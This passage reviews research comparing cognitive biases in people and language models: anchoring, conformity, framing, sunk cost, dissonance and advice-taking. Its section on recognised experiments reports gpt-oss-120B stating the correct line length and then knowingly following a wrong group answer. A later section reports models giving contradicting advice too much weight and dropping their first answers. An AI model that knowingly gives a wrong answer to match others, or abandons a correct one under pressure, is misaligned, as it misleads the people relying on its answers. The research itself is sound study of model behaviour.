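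In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with anchoring questions about either general-knowledge quantities or invented commodities, for which the model could not have learned an answer. In some prompts, Bose told the model that it was taking part in a study of anchoring, or gave it an agreeable or sceptical personality. Each combination produced 150 to 160 usable replies.

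The median anchoring index for known quantities was 0.000 under all six combinations of label and personality. For invented quantities it ranged from 0.90 to 1.01, so the model usually repeated the anchor or gave a number very close to it. The human figure, about 0.49, is about halfway between the two.

The median can be zero even if the anchor had some pull on almost half the questions. On 3 to 4 per cent of the invented questions, the model seemed to reject an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger.

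Bose points out that the model may have been right to follow the anchor for an invented commodity, because the prompt contained no other information. A standard formula for combining two uncertain estimates makes this more precise. Suppose a person or model gives weight *w* to the anchor and the rest to its own estimate:

final estimate = *w* × anchor + (1 − *w*) × own estimate

If the high and low anchors get the same weight, the two final estimates differ by *w* times the distance between the anchors. The anchoring index therefore equals *w*. If the errors in the two sources are independent and neither source is biased, the most accurate weight is:

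*w* = variance of own estimate ÷ (variance of own estimate + variance of anchor)

Variance measures how far a source tends to be from the truth. For a known fact, the variance of the model's own estimate is close to zero, so *w* should be close to zero. For an invented quantity, the model's own estimate is useless, so *w* should be close to 1, provided the anchor is informative. If both sources are equally reliable, *w* is 0.5, so people with an index of 0.49 behave as if the anchor were about as reliable as their own guess.

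The formula can describe all three results, but it doesn't establish that any of them is rational. Whether they are rational depends on how reliable the anchor is, and an irrelevant number should get no weight, even if the model has no other information. Jhang's comparison of random and reliable anchors would show whether a model gives reliable anchors more weight when estimating invented quantities. A rational model would also report low confidence in an estimate based on a single number, but an index calculated only from estimates doesn't measure confidence.

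### Does partial knowledge work differently?

Bose suggests that the model lacks the middle range seen in people, who rely partly on an anchor when they know something about the answer. *The Robustness of Anchoring in a Naturalistic VR‐Based Task* (2026) reports that people can remain anchored even when reliable information about the quantity is in front of them as they judge it. *What have I just done?* reports that anchors influenced people's judgments of their own recent behaviour as much as their judgments of other people's, although people presumably know more about their own.

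Bose's experiment tested only the two extremes of knowledge, so what happens between them is conjecture. The human results are also hard to compare with the model's, because Jacowitz and Kahneman chose quantities that their students were uncertain about, and a large language model can recall many of these, including the length of the Mississippi. A question that tests partial knowledge in a student may test only recall in a model. A fair comparison would match the questions by how well each person or model could answer them before seeing the anchor.

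Earlier experiments on models found intermediate effects, including an index of about 0.13 for small open models and 0.45 for GPT-4. But an all-or-nothing pattern can also produce an intermediate average. For example, a model that ignores the anchor on half the questions and scores 0.9 on the other half averages 0.45. Owusu and Feldman found that anchoring weakens as confidence rises, which fits a gradual effect better, but the best test would be to plot each question's index against the model's confidence when it answers without an anchor.

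The same problem affects the human data. Researchers usually ask each person a question only once, because someone who has seen an anchor can't answer again as if they hadn't. A group's intermediate result could therefore come from everyone moving partway toward the anchor, or from some people following it and others ignoring it.

### Do models repeat experiments they have read about?

Language models have read descriptions of the classic experiments, and many descriptions include the results. A model might reproduce a bias because it recognises the experiment and knows how participants are supposed to behave. Bose tested this by naming the experiment in some prompts and not in others. The table shows results for gpt-oss-120B without an assigned personality, next to the human figures that Bose used for comparison:

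| Test | Experiment not named | Experiment named | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, known facts | 0.000 | 0.000 | about 0.49 |
| Anchoring, invented quantities | 0.951 | 1.010 | about 0.49 |
| Conformity to a wrong group answer | 0.000 | 0.833 | about 0.37 |
| Framing | 0.020 | 0.619 | about 0.50 |
| Sunk cost | 0.000 | 0.000 | about 0.35 |

The last three rows refer to the textbook versions of the tests. Conformity is the share of answers that follow the group in Solomon Asch's experiment, where several people give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. Framing is the difference in how often people choose a safe option when the outcome is described as lives saved versus lives lost. Sunk cost is the increase in willingness to continue a project after a reminder of the money already spent.

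Naming the experiment greatly increased the model's conformity. The model often stated the correct line length and then wrote that it would follow the group anyway. It may have recognised the experiment and acted as subjects are expected to, or it may have treated the word "conformity" as an instruction. Naming the experiment made little difference to two Llama models. It also made little difference to anchoring, so imitation of a textbook subject is unlikely to explain why gpt-oss-120B followed the anchor on invented quantities.

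*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang et al., 2026) reconstructed 12 classic studies, including Jacowitz and Kahneman's, and ran them on ten models. It scored how likely the model and human data were to support the same conclusion, with 1 meaning full agreement. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.53. On individual tests, models tended either to match the human result closely or to miss it almost completely. The overall scores average over many kinds of study, so they don't measure how well the models reproduced anchoring.

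Liu and colleagues also asked two of the models to identify the source of two studies. GPT-OSS-120B recognised a study of moral judgment in only 5 per cent of runs but matched its result almost perfectly, scoring 0.997. DeepSeek V3.2 recognised a game about trust in 95 per cent of runs but scored only 0.293 on it. Recognition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing a human result, at least in these two studies, which did not test anchoring. Rewriting the materials changed the average scores by at most 5.2 percentage points.

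Bose did find one result that looks like recall. When the prompt named the conformity experiment and gave Llama 3.3 70B an agreeable personality, the model followed the group 46.2 per cent of the time on the familiar line task, but only 3.8 per cent of the time on a new task with the same structure. Researchers have thus measured an influence of memorised experiments for some models and tests, but they can't assume it for all.

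### A transcript instead of a memory

People remember their answers for a while, and perhaps their doubts, whereas a model that answers without hidden thinking has only the transcript. This difference follows from how the systems work, so no behavioural experiment is needed to establish it.

Experiments that replace a model's answer resemble choice blindness experiments but differ in how the swap can be detected. Johansson's participants could have used their memory of the face they chose, but usually didn't. A model can only judge whether the planted answer is right or is something it would write. When Kumaran and colleagues planted an obviously wrong letter, Gemma usually corrected it, which it could do by solving the problem again. This result is weak evidence of how models would handle a planted preference, because a choice between faces has no correct answer to work out.

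Hidden thinking complicates this difference, because a model whose thinking remains in the context has something closer to a record of its doubts. Many systems remove the thinking before the next turn, so the model can see its earlier answer but not the reasoning that led to it. Experiments could test whether keeping the thinking makes a model better at noticing a changed answer.

People also rely on written records. Someone who returns to an old document may defend a conclusion without remembering why they wrote it. An experiment could secretly reverse some of the conclusions in people's earlier drafts and then ask them to continue writing. This would be closer to a model working from a transcript than a test of fresh memories would be.

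### Does a model have a self-image to protect?

Dissonance theory says that people defend a choice partly because doubting it is unpleasant. Later versions emphasise self-image more, since a bad choice can make someone feel foolish. The usual description of a language model doesn't require such a motive, but that is a poor reason to conclude that models lack one, and behaviour alone can't settle the question.

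People may continue a failing project to avoid admitting a mistake. In Bose's study, the model's sunk-cost effect was exactly zero in nine of twelve conditions and never larger than 0.019 in the other three. Bose suggests that the model may lack an equivalent of pride or anticipated regret, but notes that the experiment can't establish this. The prompts also made the right choice unusually clear by stating that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective.

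The human figure of 0.35 may make the difference look more general than it is. Klein and colleagues tested a sunk-cost scenario about attending a football game in freezing weather. The effect averaged only 0.27 standard deviations and was significant in half of the samples. The two figures come from different scenarios and are on different scales, but the replication shows that people don't always have a strong sunk-cost effect either.

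In some experiments, models behaved in ways that look more like self-protection. They expressed more confidence in an answer labelled as their own, even if they had not chosen it. Steven Lehr and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o also behaved like people in a classic type of dissonance experiment. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rated him. Its ratings moved toward the position in the essay, and they moved further when the prompt appeared to let it choose which essay to write.

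A model could produce this result without a motive to appear consistent, because the essay gives it arguments to follow, as a rationale does. The effect of choice is harder to explain this way, but the model may have learned from human writing that people who choose to defend a position usually believe it. Bem's theory explains people in much the same way. The ownership and choice effects have been measured, but any claim that models have or lack a self-image remains conjecture.

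### Removing the answer and trying again

Kumaran and colleagues could test the same model with and without its earlier answer. With people, researchers have to compare those who saw an anchor with others who didn't. This comparison gives a good estimate of the average effect but can't show what a particular person would have said without the anchor.

In 2001, Matthew Lieberman and colleagues asked patients with amnesia to rank art prints, choose between pairs of them and rank them again. The patients' rankings shifted toward the prints they had chosen as much as the rankings of people with normal memories did, even though the patients could not remember their choices. This seems to show that a choice can affect later preferences without a conscious memory of it. But Chen and Risen later pointed out that the first ranking in this kind of design measures preferences imprecisely, so some or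 all of the change may reflect preferences the participants already had.

Rerunning a model is less useful when researchers want to compare the results with a group of people, because every run measures the same system, while people can differ in knowledge, habits and personality. Bose found an example in a test where participants state a preference and guess how many others share it. People usually overestimate agreement with their own view. In the model's version of the test, the "others" were more runs of the same model, which agreed with each other far more than people do. This made the model seem to underestimate agreement by 3.8 to 18.5 points.

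Human anchoring studies, by contrast, measure groups well but individuals badly. Röseler (2024) found that most tasks give very unreliable scores for a person's susceptibility to anchoring. So the claim that a model anchors more than the average person can be clear for a given set of questions, but the claim that it is like a person who anchors easily refers to a trait that psychologists can't yet measure reliably.

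### Are they the same biases?

The best reason to treat anchoring in people and models as alike is that similar conditions change it. Anchors have less influence on people who feel they know more and on models that are more confident. Informative anchors influence people more than random ones, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest the same is true of stronger models. More time did not reliably reduce anchoring in Röseler and colleagues' experiments with people, and neither did more thinking in the models that Kraishan tested. In Wu, Guo and Yiu's experiment with 289 people, an anchor also had more influence when it came before the background information.

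These similarities are enough to make human experiments a useful source of tests. The cause of anchoring may not matter for a practical decision either, such as whether to show a colleague or a model the previous estimate.

The similarities are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because any system that combines its own estimate with an outside number will rely more on that number when its own estimate is less certain. The weighting formula above predicts this for a person, a language model or a spreadsheet. Models also learn from human writing, so they could reproduce a human pattern without the process that causes it in people.

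People and models sometimes err in opposite directions. In experiments on advice, people typically give too little weight to an opinion that differs from their own. Gemma gave contradicting advice more than twice the weight it deserved, and GPT-4o was also too ready to abandon its first answer. Someone who assumed that models underweight advice as people do would therefore correct for the wrong error. Naming the experiment to a model can also move it from complete independence to frequent conformity, a much larger change than one would expect from telling human participants a study's title.

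The mechanism matters most when choosing a remedy. If people anchor because they retrieve one-sided facts, asking them to think of reasons the anchor is wrong should help. The same request might help a model by adding other facts to its context, or it might repeat the anchor and make it more prominent. Remedies that work on people therefore need separate tests on models.
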